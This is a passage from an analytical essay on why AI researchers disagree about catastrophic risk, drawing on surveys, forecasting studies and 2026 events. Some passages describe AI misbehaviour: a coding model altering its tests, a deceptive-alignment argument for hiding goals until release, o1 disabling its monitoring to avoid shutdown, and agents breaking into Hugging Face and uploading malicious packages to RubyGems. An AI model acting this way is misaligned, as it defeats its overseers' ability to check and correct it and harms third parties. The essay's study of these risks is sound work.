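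If these two figures describe the same people, at least half of the sample did not agree that current methods can produce AGI but did think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Since 27 per cent agreed with the first statement, 73 per cent did not. Adding the 77 per cent who agreed with the second gives 150 per cent, so at least 50 per cent must belong to both groups. The overlap can be at most 73 per cent.

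But some of the people who didn't agree gave a neutral answer rather than disagreeing. The average response to the first statement was 2.54 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), about halfway between "disagree" and "neutral."

Concern is also much weaker than expecting doom. In the same survey, 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. By the same arithmetic, at least 20 per cent of respondents must have thought both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. Those views are consistent, but they don't amount to doomerism. Some respondents may not have had AGI in mind. When asked to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one said it was that the danger comes from rogue AI rather than from slow harms such as fake news and inequality. Another said it was that those warning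 of catastrophe are talking only about LLMs.

The averages for different professions look rather different from the overall result:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

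Safety researchers were both the most worried and the most inclined to think that current methods can reach AGI, so their answers alone would suggest that the two beliefs go together. The academics tended to doubt that current methods can reach AGI, but their average response to the last statement was still almost exactly "agree".

The sample included only ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship in Cambridge. Their averages are all whole numbers of sevenths (3.57 is 25 divided by 7), so only seven seem to have answered these questions. If one of them had switched from "agree" to "disagree" on the first statement, the average would have fallen to 3.29. The difference between professions is plausible, but this survey is weak evidence of how large it is.

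Field also found that people who thought existing methods could produce AGI were less likely to say that AGI is too far away to worry about. The correlation was −0.31, so answers to one statement account for only about a tenth of the variation in answers to the other. Field identifies two broad outlooks, in which people see AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. Those who saw it as a tool tended to want AGI sooner and to believe they could switch off a misbehaving AI. Field doesn't list confidence in current methods as part of either outlook.

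### Do people who expect AGI fear it more?

O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed a much larger sample, which allows a similar comparison. They asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI and sorted the written answers into categories. Only about 3 per cent named existential risk, compared with 11 per cent for malicious use, 9 per cent for misinformation and 7 per cent for jobs. Among those who called AGI inevitable, 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment and 2 per cent named hype. Among those who disagreed, the figures were 1 per cent and 10 per cent.

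So the beliefs go together, but most people who expect AGI worry mainly about something else. Assuming believers and disbelievers were equally likely to write an answer, about 95 believers and nine disbelievers gave existential risk or alignment as their main worry, while some 1,800 believers named something else. Those who called AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and Tech Brew (2025) reports that they tended to see more benefits than risks. Expecting AGI seems to make people more likely both to fear it and to welcome it.

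The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences, so its results can show whether their fear grew as they came to expect advanced AI sooner. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on 738 responses from 2022 and 2,778 from October 2023, and compares them with a survey from 2016. The researchers asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked respondents to assume that it will exist and to estimate how likely various long-run outcomes would then be.

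| Survey | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence by | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome if it exists |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% |

The expected date of AGI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but the median estimate of the danger didn't change and the mean fell from 14 to 9 per cent. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the added ones had similar opinions. This question is about the chance of doom given AGI, so people can expect AGI sooner without changing their answer. However, anyone who believed that a rushed arrival would be more dangerous should have raised their estimate, and on the whole the respondents didn't.

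### How the question changes the answer

News reports often cite the AI Impacts surveys as evidence that many researchers fear extinction. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 3 per cent of their respondents were most worried about existential risk. Both findings can be right, because a researcher who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance in the long run may still worry more about jobs or fake news. Neither question can be used to count doomers, since asking about probability includes some people who rarely think about extinction, and asking for the biggest worry leaves out anyone who ranks extinction a close second.

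Most respondents don't fit the usual labels. Grace and colleagues report that 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59 per cent of the pessimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good one.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain they are. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the debate over the survey with effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as an existential threat. It also reports critics' complaint that this focus distracts from problems such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Who runs a survey is a reason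 to check its questions carefully, but it doesn't show that the answers are wrong.

The survey's own results are a better reason for caution, because they depended on how the question was framed. Respondents gave even odds that machines could do every task by 2047, but put even odds for every occupation at 2116, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. People asked to name a year for a given probability put even odds 17 years away, while the answers of people asked to give a probability for a given year implied 34 years.

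The extinction questions have a similar problem. When asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in any way, 47 per cent of respondents gave more than a 10 per cent chance. When asked how likely this was to happen because people could not control advanced AI, 51 per cent did, even though the narrower event can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, and the gap is small enough to be random variation. Even so, respondents evidently had no firm probability in mind. We can safely conclude that many researchers don't regard extinction as negligible, but not that their best estimate is 5 per cent rather than 2 or 10.

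### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people disagree about doom because they have never properly considered the other side's case. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what divides them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the project recruited 11 risk sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI, many of them AI safety researchers. The participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

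All the participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent among sceptics and fell from 25 to 20 per cent among concerned participants. Several of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the response of governments and the public to GPT-4 rather than the arguments they had heard. In Field's survey, reading a short passage, such as an essay by Russell on alignment or a news article that avoided the subject, also made little difference to participants' views.

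The two groups hardly disagreed about whether advanced AI would be built. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people's thinking in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. Dividing each group's estimate of catastrophe by its estimate for powerful AI gives a rough chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives:

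- Sceptics: 0.12 ÷ 90 = about 0.13 per cent
- Concerned: 20 ÷ 88 = about 23 per cent

The concerned group's figure is about 170 times as high. Dividing the medians gives only an approximate figure, because the median person on one question may not be the median person on the other. But it is enough to show that the groups disagreed about what powerful AI would do, and hardly at all about whether it would exist.

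This project defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The definition excludes a future in which people live comfortably but machines are permanently in charge, which most of the worried would also call doom. When asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the two groups gave median estimates of 1 and 32 per cent, so they disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive.

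The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The median sceptic gave a 30 per cent chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery, while the median concerned participant gave 40 per cent. Both groups expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future, the sceptics in 2450 and the concerned group in 2045. Many of these sceptics therefore thought the doomers were wrong mostly about the speed. Some sceptics said that even a 1 per cent risk was far too high.

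### Why better predictions about 2030 would not end the argument

The main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer together. The organisers and participants came up with about 250 candidates, made quick forecasts on 33 of them and studied four in depth. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 per cent.

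An illustration from their report helps to explain why even an informative question does so little. A concerned participant puts the risk at 25 per cent. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that some question will turn out in a reassuring way, in which case she would lower her estimate to 6.2 per cent. Otherwise she would raise it to 29.7 per cent. Her expected estimate afterwards is

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

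which is where she started. This has to be so, because if she expected the answer to reassure her on balance, she should already be less worried. Most of the time, the answer would leave her slightly further from the sceptics.

The groups also needed different evidence to change their minds. Most of the questions whose answers would have moved the concerned group were about progress in alignment, while the sceptics needed to see new lethal technologies or an AI actually seeking power and doing harm. The break-in at Hugging Face is much closer to the evidence the sceptics asked for than any argument they heard in 2023. They made their forecasts three years before the incident, so the forecasts can't show how far it would have moved them.

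The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* concludes that the groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap. But a commenter there noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out the first point in that group's own summary, which was that survival requires many things to go right.

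The institute thinks part of the disagreement goes beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones. The concerned were also readier to trust arguments with many steps. One commenter replied that they have to rely on such arguments, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain it, while a sceptic can point out that nothing like it has ever happened. Another answered that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong. That is a good reason to give the doomers' case less weight, but it's unclear how much less, because the historical evidence differs depending on whether we compare AI with earlier technologies or with earlier species.

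The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them is not evidence of how far apart people are in general. Open Philanthropy, a funder that has long treated AI as a serious danger, paid for the project, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants. The project does show that intelligent people can spend weeks on each other's arguments and barely change their minds.

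### Where two other camps agree

Late in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement of common ground with several of the people behind AI 2027 in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology as long as it falls short of a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that companies should be more open about what they are building, and that a secret intelligence explosion inside a company would be bad.

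The institute's two groups agreed that powerful AI was coming and disagreed about whether it would be deadly. In the joint statement, both sides agree that strong AGI would be extraordinary if it came soon, but much of their remaining disagreement is about whether it will. They also agree that AI may soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks and still fail at mundane tasks, which is a fair description of late 2026.

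A joint statement leaves out what its authors could not agree on, and this one doesn't give their probabilities of doom. The statement shows that someone can move from one camp towards the other by changing their mind about what AI can do. That would not be enough to move the sceptics in the institute's project, who already expected powerful AI.

### Whose forecasts have been better

If argument can't settle the matter, people might trust whoever has predicted AI best so far. Williams cites a forecast that gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching a gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad by 2025, the year it did so. The forecast came from superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament, from which the institute recruited the sceptics. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the superforecasters' median date for the achievement was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, so the superforecasters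 were about ten years too late and the experts about five.

The same superforecasters gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3 per cent. One group's forecast about the olympiad was closer, but that does not establish that its extinction forecast is closer too.

One miss is weak evidence by itself, because an event with a 2.3 per cent chance should happen about once in 43 times. But other forecasts have also been too slow. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey put only a few tasks well beyond the mid-2030s. One of these was solving a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, which AI did, with some help, in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute said this year that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

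However, researchers in 2016 were apparently too optimistic about many tasks. Of 18 tasks that appeared in both the 2016 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, respondents in 2023 gave later dates for 15. The record is strong evidence against the prediction that AI would stall after 2022, but it doesn't show that AI always advances faster than researchers expect.

### Why a good record on capabilities does not settle doom

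Jensen Huang and Daniel Kokotajlo both expected AI to improve quickly, but Huang thinks talk of extinction is nonsense, while Kokotajlo fears it. An AI system winning an olympiad medal therefore doesn't show which of them is right about the danger. Their forecasts of what AI can do could be equally accurate for years without settling that disagreement. Forecasting records on capabilities do help in judging a separate question, whether current systems lead to AGI.

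The numbers from the adversarial collaboration also show that a sceptic could have badly underestimated AI progress and still have almost no reason to be more afraid of catastrophe. If the median sceptic raised her chance of powerful AI by 2100 from 90 to 100 per cent, but still gave catastrophe a 0.13 per cent chance once such AI existed, her overall estimate of the risk would rise from 0.12 to 0.13 per cent.

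She might change her mind for other reasons. The sceptics based their view partly on the world changing slowly, and did not expect AI to become the dominant force until 2450. If AI is moving much faster than they thought, governments will have less time to respond and machines may far surpass people much sooner. That should raise the chance of catastrophe given AGI. But even if she multiplied that chance by ten, her total would be about 1.3 per cent, still far below the concerned group's 20 per cent.

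Forecasters also have no track record on anything that resembles doom. In the competition that compared superforecasters with other participants, the average question was open for 214 days. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead beat a simple extrapolation from the past on some kinds of question, though they were much less accurate than when forecasting two years ahead or less. Nobody knows how much skill forecasters have when looking 77 years ahead at an event that has never happened.

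Waiting to see which group is right won't help much either, partly because a catastrophe might leave nobody to check the forecasts. Suppose the concerned group is right that the chance of a catastrophe between 2023 and 2100 is 20 per cent, and the danger is the same every year. The chance of one by 2030 would be only about 2 per cent. Someone who began by thinking the two groups equally likely to be right, and saw no catastrophe by 2030, should raise their confidence in the sceptics only from 50 per cent to about 50.5 per cent. If the danger comes mostly after AI surpasses people, a safe 2030 would be even weaker evidence.

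## How training, employers and mutual suspicion shape the camps

Forecasting records can't settle the doom question, so people's views depend largely on how they were trained to think about machines and what they think of the other camp. In *More Is Different for AI* (January 2022), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt described two ways of thinking about AI's dangers, which he calls the engineering approach and the philosophy approach.

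Steinhardt uses "engineer" for someone who starts from existing systems and looks for problems that are already serious, or small but likely to grow. A philosopher, in his terms, starts from the limit of very capable systems and will use thought experiments, such as the paperclip maximiser, that would be implausible with present ones. Both think misaligned objectives matter, the engineer because of cases like Facebook's recommendation system and the philosopher because of arguments like Bostrom's. They disagree more about which failures will last. A philosopher may expect more data to fix a self-driving car's confusion on unusual roads, and worry instead about situations where people can't supply data even in principle.

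Steinhardt began mostly on the engineering side. He puts the typical machine-learning researcher's sympathy for the philosophical approach at about 0 per cent, and says the strongest supporters of that approach think most engineering work is at best irrelevant to long-term safety.

### A model that games its test

Suppose a coding model earns a reward when its program passes a set of tests, and it sometimes alters the tests instead of fixing the program. An engineer would measure how often this happens, repair the tests and train the model again. Steinhardt suggested measuring how much more easily models fool people who have five seconds to judge an answer than people who have two minutes or thirty minutes. He expected closer supervision to reduce cheating and more capable models to increase it, but nobody knew by how much.

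A philosopher would ask what a perfect planner with its own goal would do. Suppose such a model gains a point each time it cheats, and training would remove the habit after ten cheats. Cheating from the start would earn it at most 10 points. If it behaves well for all 1,000 training answers, its goal survives, and it can cheat on every answer after release. So it would look perfectly honest in every test. Steinhardt works through a general version of this argument, known as deceptive alignment, in *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes*. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn, with the model changing its behaviour at release.

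Waiting is better than cheating immediately only if the model gives a lot of weight to the distant future. If it gives each answer 0.1 per cent less weight than the one before, and people use it indefinitely, waiting is worth about 368 points. With a reduction of 1 per cent per answer, waiting is worth only about 0.004 points, so cheating immediately is better.

Steinhardt at first found the story crazy, then realised he was reacting to how bad the models of the time were at long-term planning, and that they could get better at it as they grew. He still doubted that rewards alone explain why training would produce a deceptive model, since an honest one would score just as well. He also thought a model would probably learn what its trainers want before it could make long plans. He concluded that something like the story might happen, though many details would differ, and that researchers should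 check how a model reaches its answers as well as the answers.

He compares the situation to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi built in Chicago by stacking uranium. A pile of 56 layers would do nothing, but an unsupervised pile of 57 would consume itself within two hours and kill everyone nearby. Someone who extrapolated from the first 56 layers would have expected nothing from the next. Fermi knew where the threshold was because he had a theory and could measure how close the pile was to it. AI researchers have no such theory or measurement, so they can use a thought experiment to identify a possible threshold, but not to find where it is or confirm that it exists.

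Researchers have since begun to test some of these ideas. Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* quotes results from OpenAI's 2024 tests of its o1 model. When o1 had reason to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down for acting on its goal, it tried to disable the monitoring in 5 per cent of cases. OpenAI had given it unusual freedom to misbehave, so the figure doesn't predict how often this would happen in ordinary use. Such a test also can't detect models that hide their intentions successfully, which is the case the philosophers fear most.

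### What each group knows

People who take Steinhardt's two approaches read different things, and Field surveyed researchers on how well they knew concepts from each. Of his respondents, 63 per cent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals give a system reasons to seek survival and resources. The figure was 58 per cent for scalable oversight, the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors. Safety researchers knew somewhat less about some machine-learning concepts, such as Markov random fields, a way of modelling how uncertain quantities depend on their neighbours.

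The people who knew least about safety concepts also tended to be the least concerned, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But the link is weak, since his strongest correlation was −0.30, between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. That knowledge accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in the belief. Familiarity had almost no correlation (0.09) with agreeing that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

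Even a strong correlation wouldn't show which came first. Reading about instrumental convergence might make people worry, but worried people are also more likely to read about it. A few specialists could also produce the whole pattern. Suppose ten safety researchers all know the term and are all worried. Of 100 other people, 30 know the term and 15 of them are worried, as are 35 of the 70 who don't know it. Overall, 62.5 per cent of the people who know the term are worried, compared with 50 per cent of those who don't, even though knowing the term is unrelated to worry among the other 100 people.

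An experiment would be better evidence, but neither Field's short reading passages nor the Forecasting Research Institute's eight weeks of argument changed people's views much. People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. In Field's survey, 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14 per cent of respondents agreed while knowing little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the term for this idea.

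### Are the doubters engineers?

*Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (Riley, 2024) lists scientific sceptics who think that more data and computing power alone won't turn LLMs into AGI. Most work at universities and study minds, brains or language. The list includes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Iris van Rooij of Radboud University. Marcus is a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science. So the two camps don't divide into engineers who doubt current systems and philosophers who fear doom.

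Some of the doubters are engineers too. In Field's survey, industry respondents were at least as doubtful as academics that existing methods can produce AGI. But "industry" includes many firms that have never built a frontier model, and opinion seems to be different at the few companies that build them.

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wrote that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of AI progress. The signatories included Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist,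 and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. Zhao added that the leading laboratories are "very close to AI that can exceed even the best people" by almost every measure of intelligence.

The letter doesn't mention extinction or call for an immediate slowdown, so people could sign it without accepting any particular view of the danger, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* gives examples of disagreement among the signatories. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction.

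We can't infer from the letter how many people at these companies are doomers. But it does show that many of the people who build current systems, including some of the most senior, think a loss of control is possible and worth preparing for.

### Does talk of doom sell AI?

Many people suspect that warnings about superhuman machines are advertisements for the companies that make them. Marcus made a milder accusation in March 2026. He argued that doomers, most of whom he thinks meant well, had hurt their own cause by announcing that AGI was near, because this gave LLM companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that LLMs were critical to the nation's survival. He suspects that this is partly why Pete Hegseth pressed so hard for unrestricted use of Anthropic's models. He also fears that people will ignore the warnings when true AGI arrives.

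The harsher version often comes from people associated with AI ethics, such as the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. According to Obsolete, this camp favours regulation but often dismisses AGI as science fiction, or as a scam that distracts from present harms. Monroe (2026), in *The AGI Inquisition*, defends Bender and Gebru against what he calls a campaign of misogynistic online attacks, and writes that boosters and doomers are "often, the same people".

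Some people do fit that description. Amodei sells AI and warns about it, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI helped shape the wording of the employees' letter, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A leading company might also gain from rules that stop rivals catching up.

But publicity is a poor explanation for the fear itself. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were warning about AI long before companies had chatbots to sell. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns in public, The Hill reported. A company that wanted its staff to advertise the danger would have little reason to silence them. Marcus's argument about the effects of doom talk is harder to test, because nobody knows how the companies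 would have done without such talk. ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users by December 2024, and most of them probably came because they found it useful.

### Does denial protect careers and companies?

Risk sceptics face the same suspicion. Jensen Huang's chips sell best when companies develop AI at full speed. LeCun's company is worth more if LLMs turn out to be a dead end. David Sacks, who declared in 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", was a venture capitalist before he became the White House's AI adviser.

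Marcus says he has suffered a great deal for his scepticism. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he describes ridicule from Altman, Musk, LeCun and others, and hate mail from their followers. He has also written six books and become famous for his views, so it is hard to judge whether he has lost or gained overall. It is also hard to judge this for the worried employees, who earn their living from the technology they fear. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, said it is in each company's interest to move as fast as possible, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*.

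Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Two more researchers, one from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind, then announced that they were leaving for METR, as Futrelle (2026) reports in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. These resignations are good evidence that the researchers were sincere, but much weaker evidence that they were right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

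A person's interests and beliefs often favor the same position, and outsiders can't tell which is behind it. Shortly before the July letter, other companies had signed a statement supporting open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. According to Willison, Anthropic was notably absent. Amodei warned that people could misuse AI models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but Anthropic also makes its money from models that people can't download.

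### Do funding and close communities produce agreement?

Many people who fear AI meet at the same conferences and get money from the same few sources. The Cambridge fellowship that supplied most of the safety researchers in Field's survey also funded the survey, and Open Philanthropy similarly funded the Forecasting Research Institute's project and helped supply its participants. The journalist Casey Newton attended a conference on AI in Berkeley in late 2024 and couldn't remember hearing anyone argue that development should speed up.

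Doubters have communities too. When Newton criticised Marcus, Marcus quoted scathing posts from the social network Bluesky to show that many people agreed with him. But people who choose to follow a debate on the same network are unlikely to form their opinions independently.

Agreement is still some evidence, since people may agree because they have seen the same facts. But it is worth less when they have also absorbed the same mistakes. If the errors in n people's judgements are equally large and have a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is only as reliable as the average of

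n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.1, 20 people are worth about seven independent ones, and 1,200 people are worth only about ten. The long list of names under the July letter therefore adds less than it seems to. The same is true of a large majority of doubters in a survey of academics who trained in similar departments.

### Newton's two camps

When Newton wrote about the conference in December 2024, he divided AI's critics into external critics, who write about AI from outside and think it "is fake and sucks", and internal critics, who build or study it and think it "is real and dangerous". He counted himself among the internal critics and presented Marcus as the leading external critic, though he admitted that Marcus doesn't quite say that AI is fake.

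Marcus called this a false dichotomy, because a stupid AI can be dangerous. He said one person can believe at the same time that scaling LLMs won't produce AGI, that the companies' business model is doubtful, and that the tools are already powerful and unreliable enough to do harm. He wrote that he would bet a lot on diminishing returns from LLMs, but "I wouldn't bet the entire species on it". He argued that society should start preparing immediately if there was even a 5 per cent chance that he was wrong.

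Other sceptics objected as well. Riley proposed at least nine kinds of sceptic, including teachers and artists, and said the groups he described didn't think AI was fake. The programmer Simon Willison accepted his place among the "technical" sceptics, who enjoy finding out what the models can't do (Willison, 2024). Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* accused Newton of echoing industry talking points after he attended a safety-focused conference.

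Newton's critics were right that his categories combined the question of whether AI works with the question of whether it is dangerous, which left no room for Marcus's position. But Newton was right that AI was improving. He complained that sceptics focused on what AI did worst while its makers extended what it did best, and noted that GPT-4 could answer the prompts Marcus had used to show earlier models failing. Marcus replied that companies train models on his published examples, and that the models still fail on slight variations. That may well have been true of those prompts, but it can't explain the mathematical results of 2026.

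### When progress seemed to slow

A year later the doomers were having to defend their views. GPT-5 had disappointed many users in August 2025, and people were talking about an AI bubble. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said the idea of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong".

In December 2025 Obsolete published an introduction to interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. Most expected dangerous systems to arrive slightly later than they had thought a year before. "Thank God we have more time," said Jeffrey Ladish. But they were as worried as ever about what would happen when such systems arrived. Stuart Russell said that the case for concern "isn't about imminence", and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that having many people work on the problem now would be justified even if AGI were 30 years away.

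It was reasonable for them to move their dates without becoming less afraid, because slower progress is mainly evidence about when AGI will arrive. A critic could still take this as a sign that no evidence would change their minds. The interviews can't show how many people had lost their fear altogether, because anyone who had would probably no longer be a prominent advocate for AI safety.

The accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, had also declared victory too early. Within months, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the 20, had moved his forecast about a year and a half earlier.

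### After the incidents of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face and the July letter changed who was on each side of the argument. Axios observed that the companies' own founders and chief scientists were increasingly championing a campaign once led by sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres. Newton's "internal critics" were now some of the most powerful people in the industry, though they still disagreed about what to do.

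The outside critics remained divided after the incidents. Futrelle compared the incidents to cockroaches, since anyone who sees one in a kitchen should suspect an infestation. Anthropic had by then disclosed four break-ins by its agents and Meta one. OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a library of code used across the software industry, and researchers said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to it. OpenAI called the agents' actions there "benign". The comparison is a fair argument that there were more incidents to find, especially as OpenAI had taken a week to discover its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, but it doesn't show that any incident came close to ending humanity.

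Five days before Futrelle's article came out, Monroe had explained the surge in talk about AGI and extinction differently. He attributed it to the launch of GPT-6 Astra and to desperation in an industry facing expensive fuel, scarce materials and public resistance to data centres. His essay doesn't mention the break-ins, and shortages can't explain why a company's agents attacked somebody else's computers, though they may explain why the company would want to exaggerate its product.
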